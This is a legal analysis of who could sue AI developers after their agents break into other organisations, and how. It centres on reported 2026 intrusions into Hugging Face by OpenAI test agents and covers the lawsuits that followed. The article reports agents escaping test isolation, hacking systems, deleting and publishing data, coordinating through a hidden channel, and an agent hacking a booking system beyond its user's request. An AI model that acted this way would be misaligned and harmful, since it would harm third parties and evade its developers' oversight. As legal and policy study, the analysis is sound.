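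But only natural persons (human beings) can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, or the destruction or corruption of data. The directive excludes property used only for work and any data used even partly for work.

Suppose a developer launches an AI assistant in the EU in 2027. While doing a task for a user, the assistant breaks into a photo-storage company in Lyon, damages its servers, copies a customer list and deletes some customers' pictures. Assume a court finds the assistant defective.

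| Claimant | Loss | Result under the directive |
|---|---|---|
| The storage company | Repairs to its servers | No claim, because it is a company |
| A customer | Deleted family pictures | A claim, unless she can restore them free of charge |
| Another customer | Copied email address | No claim, because copying does not destroy or corrupt data |
| A wedding photographer | Deleted pictures of clients | No claim, because he used them for work |

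The company with the largest bill gets nothing under the directive, and would have to use national negligence law instead.

If the agent were a prototype that escaped from a test in San Francisco, even the customer with the deleted family pictures would probably lose. A manufacturer has a defence if it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service, and putting into service means first use within the EU. The defence would be less certain for a developer that tested its models in Europe, because putting into service includes a company's own commercial use of a product it has not sold.

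The European Commission had also proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to prove claims based on fault. It withdrew the proposal in February 2025.

### Data protection and English law

The customer with the copied email address could seek compensation under Article 82 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which covers financial and emotional harm from a breach of the regulation. A company that handled the data unlawfully is liable unless it proves that it was not in any way responsible, so the rule falls just short of strict liability.

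In a 2023 case about a hack of Bulgaria's tax agency, the EU's Court of Justice held that a person's fear of future misuse of their data can count as harm under the GDPR. The person must still prove that the fear is real and well founded. In another case that year, about Austria's postal service, the court held that a breach of the GDPR does not by itself entitle anyone to compensation.

After an AI intrusion, customers may well end up suing the hacked storage company instead of the developer. Article 82 claims are mainly against a "controller", an organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. The storage company plainly is one, and it would have to prove that its security was adequate. The developer could deny being one, because nobody there decided to collect the data. The storage company could then be left with only its own claim against the developer to recover the cost.

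English law offers less. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 imposes strict liability for defective goods, but downloaded software probably does not count as goods. Even if it did, the Act covers property damage only if the property was for private use, so it would not help a hacked company. The new EU directive does not apply in England, although the Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, began reviewing the subject in 2025.

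English judges have also kept strict liability for dangerous activities very narrow. *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), in which water from a reservoir flooded a neighbour's mine, makes a landowner liable when something exceptionally dangerous escapes and damages neighbouring land. In *Read v Lyons* (1947), the House of Lords refused to apply the rule to an explosion inside a munitions factory because nothing had escaped. An AI agent does escape, but it damages computers and data, not land. A hacked company in England would almost certainly have to prove negligence, and English courts are as reluctant as Californian ones to compensate purely financial loss.

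UK customers can use the country's own version of Article 82, which also covers distress. But mass claims are difficult. In *Lloyd v Google* (2021), decided under an older data protection law, the UK Supreme Court refused to award a uniform sum to millions of iPhone users without proof of what each had suffered.

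## What if a criminal or a customer was directing the model?

A hacked company usually has a weaker claim against the developer if someone other than the developer was directing the model. If that person was a criminal, the developer can blame them, and the victim may never learn which model was involved. If a customer's agent broke in by mistake, the victim can usually find somebody to sue, but the customer and the developer will each blame the other.

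Official warnings suggest that attacks by criminals are now more common than escapes from developers' tests. On 22 September, Martin's *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026) reported that software makers had been issuing fixes at record rates, but that nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. By 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026). The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), published on 5 December, describes campaigns since at least October against organisations worldwide, including governments and police forces.

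The US cybersecurity agency CISA also said that week that it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*). The FBI named no suspects and announced no arrests.

### When does someone else's crime excuse the developer?

Suppose a criminal opens an account under a false name and uses a commercial model to break into a payroll company. If the payroll company sued the developer for negligence, perhaps over weak safeguards or poor account monitoring, the developer would argue that the criminal caused the break-in.

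Courts once treated someone else's deliberate crime as breaking the chain of causation almost automatically, but now they mostly ask whether the crime was foreseeable. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a crime does not excuse the defendant if the risk of that crime made the defendant's conduct careless. Weak safeguards against hacking are careless because somebody may use the model to hack, so the developer could hardly call the hacking unforeseeable.

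Two California cases from the 1950s reached different results on whether owners are responsible when other people misuse their machines. In *Richards v. Stanley* (1954), a car owner who had left the key in the ignition was not liable when a thief drove carelessly and hurt someone. In *Richardson v. Ham* (1955), young men who had been drinking started an unlocked bulldozer and could not stop it. The court held that its owners had a duty to guard against such misuse, because a bulldozer attracts people who cannot control it and can do enormous damage. A model that lets an unskilled person break into companies is more like the bulldozer than the car.

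But foreseeable harm does not always create a duty of care. In *Modisette v. Apple* (2018), a driver using Apple's FaceTime video app crashed into a family's car and killed a five-year-old girl. Apple had designed a way to lock the app for drivers but had not installed it. A California appeals court still held that Apple owed the family no duty, because the link between the phone's design and the crash was too weak and such a duty would be too burdensome.

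An AI developer would rely heavily on *Modisette*. The payroll company could reply that FaceTime only distracted the driver, whereas the model carried out much of the break-in. That difference is real, but a judge might worry that California law can make each careless defendant pay for an entire financial loss. A developer that was 10% at fault might have to pay the full amount while the criminal paid nothing.

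British courts are even more reluctant. In *Smith v Littlewoods* (1987), vandals set fire to an empty cinema, and the fire damaged neighbouring buildings. The House of Lords held that the owner was not liable, because it had not known that vandals were getting in and lighting fires.

### Do the developer's own warnings help the victim?

Developers publish considerable evidence that criminals misuse their models. In November 2025, for example, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about thirty organisations and had broken into a few. Developers also rate their models' hacking ability. In the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a "High" rating meant that a model could remove existing obstacles to larger-scale cyberattacks. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* quotes Anthropic's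 claim that one of its models had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

A victim could use such statements against the developer if it made them before the attack. The developer would then find it very hard to deny that it foresaw criminal hacking. The statements are much weaker evidence of carelessness, because a threat report usually also describes how the developer caught the criminals and closed their accounts, and a high rating usually leads to stronger safeguards. The family in *Modisette* similarly used Apple's patent application to show that Apple knew of the danger, but still lost.

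A warning about a particular user helps a plaintiff far more than a general one. The closest pending cases concern a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026, in which the attacker killed eight people. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account, but the attacker opened another. Victims and families sued in California, alleging that OpenAI was negligent in not telling the police (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). The province has also sued, alleging that OpenAI's leaders rejected an internal recommendation to alert the police (Law360, *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*).

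In a suit over a shooting at Florida State University in 2025, OpenAI argues that it could not have known the attacker's plans and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. A hacked company could ask for less than these plaintiffs do. It would only have to argue that the developer should have stopped serving an account its staff had already flagged, not that it should have reported a user to the police. If staff knew that an account was attacking companies and left it open, the victim would have a good negligence claim. If the criminal came back under a new name, the victim would have to show that reasonable checks would have caught this.

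Foreign victims may also have trouble suing in the developer's home country. OpenAI wants the Tumbler Ridge cases heard in British Columbia, partly because the witnesses and records are there. It could make the same argument against a hacked company in Europe, though much of the important evidence in a hacking case would be in the developer's own logs.

### Does Section 230 protect what a model generates?

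Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act prevents US courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information "provided by another information content provider". This is why Facebook is not liable for a user's defamatory post. But a company is itself a content provider if it is responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information, as Villanueva (2026) explains in *Section 230 After ‘@Grok Is This True?’*.

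The model writes the commands, so a developer would have a weak argument that the criminal supplied the content by telling the model what to attack. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), the Ninth Circuit refused to protect a housing website that had required its users to answer discriminatory questions, and a model usually contributes much more to the content than those questions did.

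Chris Cox, a former congressman who co-wrote Section 230, thinks the law does not cover a chatbot's output, according to Reason. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested the same at a Supreme Court hearing in 2023 (GZERO Media's *Section 230 won't be a savior for generative AI*). OpenAI chose not to rely on Section 230 when a radio host, Mark Walters, sued it for defamation. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?* suggests this choice was tactical, because OpenAI could win on ordinary defamation law without risking a bad precedent.

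Courts have not settled how Section 230 applies to AI tools. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026) reports that a federal court in California protected a platform's use of AI to moderate posts, but treated Meta's use of AI to improve advertisements as a question of fact. Judges have become less willing to apply Section 230 on a motion to dismiss where an AI tool allegedly contributed to unlawful content, according to Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026). A developer therefore could not count on Section 230 to end a case early.

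A simpler reason why Section 230 should not matter much here is that a company whose servers a model has entered is not complaining about anything the developer published. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), the Ninth Circuit let parents sue over a Snapchat feature that displayed users' speed and had allegedly encouraged a fatal crash, because their claim concerned the app's design. OpenAI has also raised a free speech defence in the Florida State case, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*, but that defence would be weak against a claim about commands that damaged a server.

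Section 230 is more useful to a website that hosts models uploaded by others. If a criminal downloaded a model from Hugging Face and used it in an attack, Hugging Face could reasonably argue that the model was somebody else's information.

### Which model was it?

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the developer's involvement. The NCSC attributed the attackers' falling costs partly to "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", meaning people who sell unauthorised access to commercial models. Attackers' use of open models or illegal resellers makes it harder for victims to find a defendant.

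A reseller hides the criminal's identity, but the developer's records may still show the attack. A victim who suspects a particular developer could sue an unidentified defendant as "Doe" and subpoena those records. If the criminal ran an open-weight model on a private machine, there may be no records outside the criminal's control. The victim's logs show what the intruder did but may not show which model generated the commands.

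California has a rule for victims who can't identify the maker of a harmful product. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), women harmed by a drug their mothers had taken during pregnancy could sue several manufacturers, each liable according to its share of the market. Those manufacturers had all used the same formula, but AI models differ in their abilities and safeguards, so a court would probably not extend the rule to them.

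Even a victim who identified the model would have trouble proving that its developer's carelessness contributed to the harm. Somebody else may have retrained the model to remove its safeguards, and the developer can't close the criminal's account or withdraw their copy. The developer could also argue that the criminal would have used another free model. The victim might have to argue that publishing the model at all was careless, and a court would weigh that argument against the benefits to the model's other users.

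### When a customer's agent breaks in by mistake

In Australia, a user asked an AI agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed another person from the class, according to Axios. The harm was trivial, but an agent could do the same to a hospital's appointment system.

The hacking laws are a poor fit for this kind of case. Under *Amazon v. Perplexity*, the agent is the user's tool, so a court may well decide that the customer, not the developer, accessed the computer. But a customer who asked only for a place in a class did not intend a break-in. The victim would do better to sue both the customer and the developer for negligence, and to add a product liability claim against the developer, because here the developer supplied the agent to a customer.

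How a court divided the blame between the customer and the developer would depend on what each controlled. A customer is more at fault if it gave the agent broad powers and did not check its work. Yao describes a coding agent that reportedly published a personal attack on a software maintainer who had rejected its code. Its operator had given it wide freedom and not read the post before it appeared. The developer is more at fault if the customer gave an ordinary instruction and the agent chose an unlawful way to carry it out.

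Yao points out that even if such failures are foreseeable in general, that does not determine how a court should divide the fault. California's ban on the autonomy defence does not resolve that question either.

The victim may not need to explain how the model works internally. Anat Lior, a law professor quoted by Axios, compares an AI agent to a self-driving car. If the car runs a red light, a court may infer fault from the event itself. Ramakrishnan proposes a similar rule for negligence. If a model did something closely resembling a crime or an intentional tort, the victim could take the case to a jury without further proof of carelessness. He would also let victims recover for some purely financial harm from such acts. Both changes would greatly help a hacked company, but courts would have to adopt them first.

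### What the customer's contract changes

OpenAI's business terms of November 2023 show how a developer can pass risk to its customers. They generally limited each side's liability to what the customer had paid in the previous twelve months. The customer had to indemnify OpenAI (cover its losses) if outsiders sued over the customer's applications or over use that broke the terms. OpenAI promised to indemnify customers for intellectual property claims, but not for break-ins. Disputes went to a private arbitrator instead of a court. Developers revise such terms often and large customers negotiate their own, so the version in force at the time of the break-in matters.

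Suppose the travel firm's agent damages a server while breaking into a rival's booking system. Repairs cost $300,000, and a jury finds the developer 70% at fault and the travel firm 30%. The travel firm has paid the developer $20,000 over the past year.

The developer's terms do not limit the rival's claim, because the rival never agreed to them. The rival can demand the full $300,000 from either company. If the travel firm pays, it could normally recover the developer's $210,000 share, but the cap could reduce this to $20,000. If the developer pays, it could try to recover the money from the travel firm under the indemnity. But California courts often refuse to let a company pass on the cost of its own active carelessness unless the contract clearly allows it, so the developer might not get everything back.

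The rival may also be the developer's customer. The developer could then try to send the case to arbitration, but a court would probably refuse, because the break-in had nothing to do with the rival's own account. In 2024 Disney tried to use the terms of its streaming service to force a widower's claim over a death at a Disney World restaurant into arbitration. It gave up after a public outcry.

### How the three kinds of case compare

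Victims of a developer's own test have the best claim against the developer, followed by victims of a customer's agent and then victims of a criminal who used the model. The rule against compensating purely financial loss is a problem for all of them.

| | Developer's own test | Customer's agent | Criminal's attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the developer | Easy once it discloses the incident | Usually possible through the customer | Hard, and sometimes impossible with an open-weight model |
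| Hacking laws | Difficult, because the developer did not intend the break-in | Weak, because the customer started the agent | Very weak against the developer, though strong against the criminal |
| Negligence | Fairly strong if there were earlier warnings | Moderate, with the blame divided | Weak unless the developer ignored a specific warning |
| Product liability | Weak, because nobody had supplied the model | Stronger, if a court accepts that a model is a product | Possible, but the developer can blame the criminal |
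| Someone else who could pay | Perhaps an outside tester | The customer | Rarely anyone |

The facts of a case could change this order. If the developer's staff had flagged an account but left it open, a company attacked through that account might have a better claim than one attacked by a test agent that escaped through an unknown flaw when the developer had no earlier warning.

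## What could victims recover, and why have the companies broken into not sued?

A company that an AI agent broke into could recover mainly its cleanup costs. For a mid-sized company, these are likely to be much less than the cost of taking a developer to trial. This is probably the main reason the known victims have not sued, although none of them has publicly said so. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI to publish the agents' records and provide $100 million of computing power for other people to use. A court would be unlikely to order either.

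### Who could claim, and for what?

The hacked company usually has the largest claim and the easiest one to prove. *Hugging Face CEO Asks OpenAI for Agent Traces, $100M Compute* (Ticong, 2026) advises affected companies to record staff time and outside bills from the start, and to record any service disruption separately.

Lost business is harder to recover than response costs. The CFAA covers revenue lost while a service was down, but not revenue lost when a customer leaves a month later because it no longer trusts the company. To recover that loss, the company would need another claim, such as negligence. It would also have to overcome the economic loss rule and prove the lost profit with reasonable certainty.

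Data exposure is the hardest loss to price. OpenAI's agents copied four private code repositories from Hugging Face, but Hugging Face still has the code. A court would want evidence that someone had used the copies or that the code had become less valuable.

Some data can lose value when it is published. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol agents copied private evaluation data hosted on Hugging Face into a public dataset. A secret test is worth much less once its answers are public, because later models may learn them in training. The test's owner could reasonably claim the cost of writing a new one, though OpenAI would call this a purely financial loss.

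Independent Tribune also lists customers, workers and shareholders as possible plaintiffs. Customers and workers would have to show a loss of their own. The user whose account Claude deleted might be able to show one if the account held something valuable. A worker who spent a weekend repairing servers probably could not, because the employer bears that cost.

Shareholders have a weaker position. A fall in the value of their shares reflects the company's loss, so the claim against the developer normally belongs to the company. Shareholders can ask the board to sue and, if it wrongly refuses, bring a derivative suit on the company's behalf. But courts usually defer to a board that has decided a suit is not worth bringing. Shareholders do better suing their own company when it has hidden a security problem from them. Google's parent, Alphabet, agreed in 2024 to pay $350 million to settle such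 a suit over a flaw in its Google+ social network.

An insurer that has paid for the clean-up can usually take over the company's claim against the developer, up to the amount it paid. The insurer must show that the policy covered the loss, and it faces every defence that the developer could have used against the company. Insurers may still be more willing to sue than the companies they cover, because they have fewer reasons to stay on good terms with a developer. An insurer that expected many similar claims might also pay for a test case that no single victim could afford.

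### Can customers sue if an agent only saw their data?

A customer suing in federal court needs standing, which requires a concrete injury. The leading case is *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021). TransUnion, a credit reporting company, had wrongly marked 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers, and had sent reports on 1,853 of them to other businesses. The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that only those 1,853 could claim damages. It held that the risk of TransUnion later sending out the false alerts was not a concrete injury to the others.

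The Court also recognised that harm that is neither physical nor financial can count as an injury if it closely resembles a harm that courts have traditionally let people sue over, such as publishing someone's private information or intruding into their private affairs.

Appeals courts have since applied this to stolen data in different ways. In *Bohnak v. Marsh & McLennan* (2023), the Second Circuit, which covers New York, let a former employee sue after hackers got her name and Social Security number, comparing the exposure to the publication of private facts. In *Holmes v. Elephant Insurance* (2025), the Fourth Circuit took a narrower view, allowing plaintiffs to claim damages only if their driving licence numbers had turned up for sale online, not if hackers had merely taken them. Older decisions from the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, accept a serious risk of identity theft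 as an injury, but they predate *TransUnion*.

Customers have weaker grounds to sue over an AI intrusion than over an ordinary data theft. Criminals steal data to use it, whereas these agents were looking for test answers, and the developer has good reason to delete whatever they collected. Someone whose email address Claude downloaded therefore faces little risk of fraud and would probably lack standing. Someone whose private chats Claude read has a better argument, because reading them resembles a traditional intrusion into private affairs. Anthropic could reply that no human read them. Courts have little precedent on whether that matters, and the answer may depend on whether Anthropic's staff later read the chats in its logs.

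The ChatGPT users whose images OpenAI's agents posted online have a stronger case, because strangers could see the images. But these users are OpenAI's customers, so its terms of use may require them to arbitrate.

State courts do not have to follow the federal standing rules, so a customer could sue in a California state court instead. But the customer would still have to prove a loss that the law compensates. In *Moore v. Centrelake* (2022), a California appeals court rejected patients' negligence claim over a data breach under the economic loss rule, though it let other claims continue.

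Customers may find it easier to sue the company that held their data than the AI developer. California's privacy law lets consumers claim roughly $100 to $800 each, without proof of loss, if a business's poor security let someone steal certain unencrypted personal data, such as an email address with its password. A hacked company that sued a developer would publicise the facts its customers need for such a claim.

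### What would a suit cost?

Suppose an agent breaks into a software company with 300 employees. The company can document the following losses.

| Loss | Amount |
|---|---|
| Outside forensic firm | $120,000 |
| 600 hours of staff time at $90 an hour | $54,000 |
| Rebuilding servers and replacing credentials | $46,000 |
| Legal advice and letters to customers | $40,000 |
| Sales lost while the website was down | $40,000 |
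| Total | $300,000 |

The company also thinks it lost a $200,000 contract because of the break-in, but the client never gave a reason, so it leaves this out.

Assume that its lawyers would charge $100,000 up to the ruling on a motion to dismiss, and another $1.1 million for discovery and a trial. The company has a 50% chance of surviving the motion and then a 60% chance of winning. A jury would take off 10% for its weak password, leaving $270,000. If the case did not settle, the average result would be:

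0.5 × 0.6 × $270,000 − ($100,000 + 0.5 × $1,100,000) = −$569,000

A lawyer working for a share of the award would not take the case either, since a third of $270,000 is only $90,000. With these odds, the company would need a provable loss of about $2.4 million to break even.

California's hacking law, CDAFA, improves the figures because the court may make a losing developer pay the company's legal fees. If it always did, the average loss would fall to $209,000 and the break-even point to about $1.1 million. But the company would have to prove that the developer acted knowingly, so a 60% chance of winning at trial would be optimistic. England's loser-pays rule would help a company that won but make losing much more expensive.

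A demand letter is a much better investment than a lawsuit. It might cost the victim $10,000, and the developer could easily spend more than $300,000 defending itself if the victim sued. A sensible victim would therefore send a letter first. If the developer paid, the public might never hear of it, so the absence of lawsuits does not show that no victim has made a claim.

### What did Hugging Face ask for?

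Hugging Face reported the attack to the authorities, including the FBI. Delangue told CBS News on 2 August that this was "kind of like a mandatory disclosure" (*Transcript*, 2026). He also argued that cyberattacks had to stay illegal and that companies creating agents should be accountable for them. Independent Tribune reported that he has no plans to sue.

In late July he had publicly demanded that OpenAI release the execution traces, so that researchers could study what the engineers had asked for and what the agents then did. He had also demanded $100 million worth of computing power for the Hugging Face community to build cyber defences. The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* points out that OpenAI had no obligation to agree to either demand.

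The second demand was far larger than any likely damages award. Hugging Face had only recently passed $100 million in annual recurring revenue, according to *Hugging Face's CEO on Open Source AI* (Delangue, Jaffee and Puccini, 2026), so Delangue was asking for about a year's revenue. A court awards damages for the plaintiff's own loss and would not order a defendant to fund other people's research. Discovery could have produced the traces, but a judge would probably have let OpenAI keep much of them from the public.

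Delangue justified the size of the demand by calling the attack the first by an autonomous agent. Some security researchers thought OpenAI had simply failed to isolate its test properly. The Next Web notes that the attack might justify a fund for the whole field if it revealed a new kind of danger, but might call only for an apology if it was one company's mistake. The researchers' account would be more useful in court, because negligence law compensates harm caused by carelessness whether or not the danger is new.

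OpenAI has since met part of the first demand. On 26 August it published a 37-page technical report, and the research groups METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis of the agents' behaviour. OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7–13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Three researchers spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises. OpenAI removed some material from their analysis. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) say in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that this material was not important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise.

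OpenAI's summary quotes only short extracts from the agents' reasoning. Delangue continued to call for a law requiring companies to publish traces, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. There is no public sign that OpenAI has released the full traces or provided the computing power. It may have shared more with Hugging Face privately, since it said in July that it was taking part in a forensic investigation.

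These publications would help Hugging Face in court. In its summary, OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That would be evidence that better monitoring could have prevented the loss.

### How does the sale to Nvidia affect a claim?

On 3 September Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, announced that it would buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion (Axios, *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal*, 2026). The deal faces antitrust reviews in the US and the EU (MLex, *Nvidia's Hugging Face openness pledge identifies US, EU antitrust fault line*).

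If Nvidia buys Hugging Face as a whole, Hugging Face will keep its right to sue, but Nvidia will decide whether to use it. Until the sale closes, Hugging Face's managers may need Nvidia's consent to start or settle a major lawsuit, as agreements of this kind often require. Even without such a clause, they would hesitate to begin a long dispute in the middle of a sale. A $5 million claim would be about 0.04% of the sale price.

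Nvidia would have little reason to sue afterwards. OpenAI is one of its major customers (*It's official*, Nusca, 2026), and Nvidia has invested in OpenAI. Hugging Face's present shareholders could not easily sue on the company's behalf either. Under Delaware law, which governs most large American companies, shareholders normally lose the right to bring such a suit, called a derivative suit, when a merger ends their ownership.

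The announcement came too late to explain Delangue's first response, which TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026) reported on 29 July, five weeks earlier. Talks could already have been under way by then, because Delangue said of the deal that "the planets aligned" during the summer. Nvidia, OpenAI's chip supplier, had also been an investor in Hugging Face since 2023, but no published evidence shows that this link influenced the decision not to sue.

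### Why have the victims not sued?

Tyler Whitmer founded LASST, an advocacy group that has sued OpenAI. He thinks there are "structural reasons" why Hugging Face has done nothing. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) quotes the remark without listing the reasons. Whitmer may have meant the sale or other business ties, but that is a guess. He also has an interest in the answer, because his group has to explain why it sued when Hugging Face, the obvious plaintiff, did not.

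Delangue may also have chosen not to sue because he had other aims. In his statements, he treated the attack as a problem for the whole industry and used it to argue for openly available models, which Hugging Face hosts. The day after he made his demands, Nvidia launched an alliance to promote such models for cyber defence, with Hugging Face as a founding member. A lawsuit over repair bills would have added little to that campaign, and lawyers would have told him to stop talking about the facts. His statements show these aims, but it is an inference that they led him not to sue.

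Hugging Face is worth almost $13 billion, and its provable loss was probably small by comparison, though it has not published a figure. Its employee Adrien Carreira told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", which does not help a claim for damages. Even a $2 million loss would hardly justify a lawsuit that distracted the company's managers for years.

Uncertainty about the law must also have discouraged victims from suing, though none has said so. Delangue may have made a claim under the federal hacking law harder to win in his CBS interview, where he compared OpenAI's system to a dishwasher and blamed the attack on engineers' mistakes. OpenAI could quote him to argue that it lacked the intent the law requires, although the same remarks would support a negligence claim.

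A suit would also let the developer examine the victim's own security. OpenAI, for example, could demand Hugging Face's old security audits and staff messages about known weaknesses, and use them to argue that Hugging Face was partly to blame. No victim has given this as a reason for not suing. The risk probably matters less to Hugging Face, which has already published a detailed account of how the agents got in, than to the companies that Anthropic and Meta have not named.

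Reputation may be those companies' strongest reason not to sue. Their customers may not know about the break-ins, and American courts rarely let a business sue under a false name. A company that Claude entered through a weak password would have to reveal this publicly to recover a few hundred thousand dollars. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* mentions three companies that Google's Gemini hacked during tests in May, and they may face the same problem.

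The best-documented reason companies have not sued is that they did not notice the intrusion. The first two organisations that Anthropic contacted had detected nothing. This explains only a delay, because a victim can sue once the developer has told it what happened. Other victims may still not know, particularly if the developer never searched its records or could not work out whose machine its agent had entered.

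A small loss and a preference for public pressure explain most of what is known about why Hugging Face has not sued. Its ties to Nvidia gave it another reason to avoid a fight after September. The cost of a suit and the wish to stay unnamed are probably enough to explain why the unnamed companies have not sued.

### How long do they still have?

Hugging Face has plenty of time. The dates below assume that the clock started when it detected the attack in mid-July 2026.

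| Claim in the US | Time limit | Hugging Face's deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Federal hacking law (CFAA) | 2 years | Mid-July 2028 |
| Negligence causing only financial loss | 2 years | Mid-July 2028 |
| Negligence causing damage to computers | 3 years | Mid-July 2029 |
| Trespass to chattels | 3 years | Mid-July 2029 |
| California's hacking law (CDAFA) | 3 years | Mid-July 2029 |

In early December 2026, the earliest deadline was therefore about 19 months away. In California, the time limit normally keeps running even if the victim does not know who caused the harm, so Hugging Face may not get extra time for the days before OpenAI came forward. The sale to Nvidia does not pause the time limit either. Under English law, a victim would have six years from the damage to bring a negligence claim.

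A victim usually has longer to sue if it has not yet discovered the intrusion. The owner of the machine that a Claude model entered in January 2026 would have until at least August 2028 to sue under the CFAA if it learned of the intrusion only after Anthropic did. Its time to sue under California law could be shorter if a court decided that it should have noticed the intrusion earlier.

The two sides can also agree privately to pause the time limit for suing while they negotiate, so a victim that has not sued by July 2028 has not necessarily given up. Evidence may disappear before the right to sue expires. A company that can reasonably expect a lawsuit must keep the relevant records, and a victim still deciding whether to sue can write to the developer now to ask it to preserve the execution traces.

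## Who has sued in the victims' place?

The advocacy group LASST and the state of California have each sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. Neither suit is likely to pay for a hacked organisation's repairs. LASST could lose before any judge decides whether OpenAI broke the law, because it must first show that it lost money or property because of the attack. California does not have to show such a loss, and it can seek penalties that no private plaintiff can.

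### LASST v. OpenAI

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York non-profit, sued the company OpenAI Group PBC and the non-profit that controls it, the OpenAI Foundation, in San Francisco Superior Court on 29 September 2026. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) cites a CNBC report that this appeared to be the first public case seeking to hold a developer liable for harm by its rogue systems.

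Only the owner or lessee of the affected computers or data can sue under California's hacking law, CDAFA, so LASST sued under the state's Unfair Competition Law (UCL) instead. The UCL prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. A plaintiff can base an "unlawful" claim on a breach of almost any other law, even one that gives the plaintiff no right to sue. LASST therefore has to prove that OpenAI violated CDAFA, but not that anyone hacked LASST.

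The lawsuit alleges that OpenAI knowingly accessed Hugging Face's systems or caused the access, took or used data, and introduced a "computer contaminant", CDAFA's term for code that interferes with a system without its owner's permission. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports the allegation that OpenAI's employees or officers acted "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness". To support this, the lawsuit cites OpenAI's decisions to switch off the safeguards and to give the agents tasks they could not solve as intended.

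LASST argues that OpenAI "straightforwardly violated California law", according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. Most of LASST's facts come from OpenAI's technical report and the outside analysis of the agents' behaviour. About 1,200 agents communicated through a hidden channel and about 700 joined the attack. Some agents' reasoning described their conduct as "out of scope and unethical", Bot Mutiny reports. This evidence concerns the agents' behaviour, but LASST has to prove what people at OpenAI knew.

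LASST also relies on AB 316, which bars developers from blaming an AI's autonomy. But it covers AI that allegedly harmed "the plaintiff", and OpenAI could argue that its agents harmed Hugging Face, not LASST. LASST would have to reply that the cost of responding to the attack harmed it too.

LASST's "unfair" claim might succeed without proof of knowledge, since a practice can be unfair without breaking another law. LASST argues that OpenAI makes other people bear the consequences of its unsafe decisions. It cites a letter in which OpenAI and other technology leaders urged organisations to make cyber defence an immediate priority. California courts disagree about how to define unfairness when the plaintiff is not a competitor, but many weigh a practice's harm against its usefulness. OpenAI would argue that tests of dangerous models are useful, and LASST would reply that OpenAI could have run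 them without a route to the internet.

LASST is asking for an injunction and its lawyers' fees, but not damages. The injunction would forbid OpenAI from "knowingly accessing or causing to be accessed" other people's computers without authorisation, including through its agents. CDAFA already forbids this, and judges are often reluctant to order a defendant simply to obey the law. If agents escaped again without anyone at OpenAI knowing, OpenAI could argue that it had not broken the order.

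LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, told Axios he hoped an injunction would push OpenAI and the rest of the industry to change how they develop models. An order to disconnect hacking tests from the internet would do this more directly. LASST has also asked for a ban on unfair practices that threaten the public with serious harm. A judge could use that request to write more specific rules, but would first need evidence that another escape was likely. LASST cites the agents' May attack on RubyGems, a public library of software packages, and their intrusions into Australian government websites. OpenAI can cite the connections it has since closed.

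OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri called the Hugging Face attack "a serious incident" but the lawsuit "completely without merit". His press statement does not show which legal defences OpenAI will use. The most obvious defence is that LASST has no right to sue.

### Did the attack cost LASST anything?

Anyone could once sue under California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL) on the public's behalf. Some lawyers abused this by threatening small businesses over minor violations that had harmed no client, and in 2004 the state's voters restricted private suits to people who had "lost money or property" because of the business practice they were challenging. Even a very small loss can qualify, since the California Supreme Court accepted an "identifiable trifle" as enough in *Kwikset v. Superior Court* (2011).

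LASST alleges that its staff "diverted dozens of hours of work" from other projects to inform regulators, civil society groups and the public about the attack. It says it gave three briefings.

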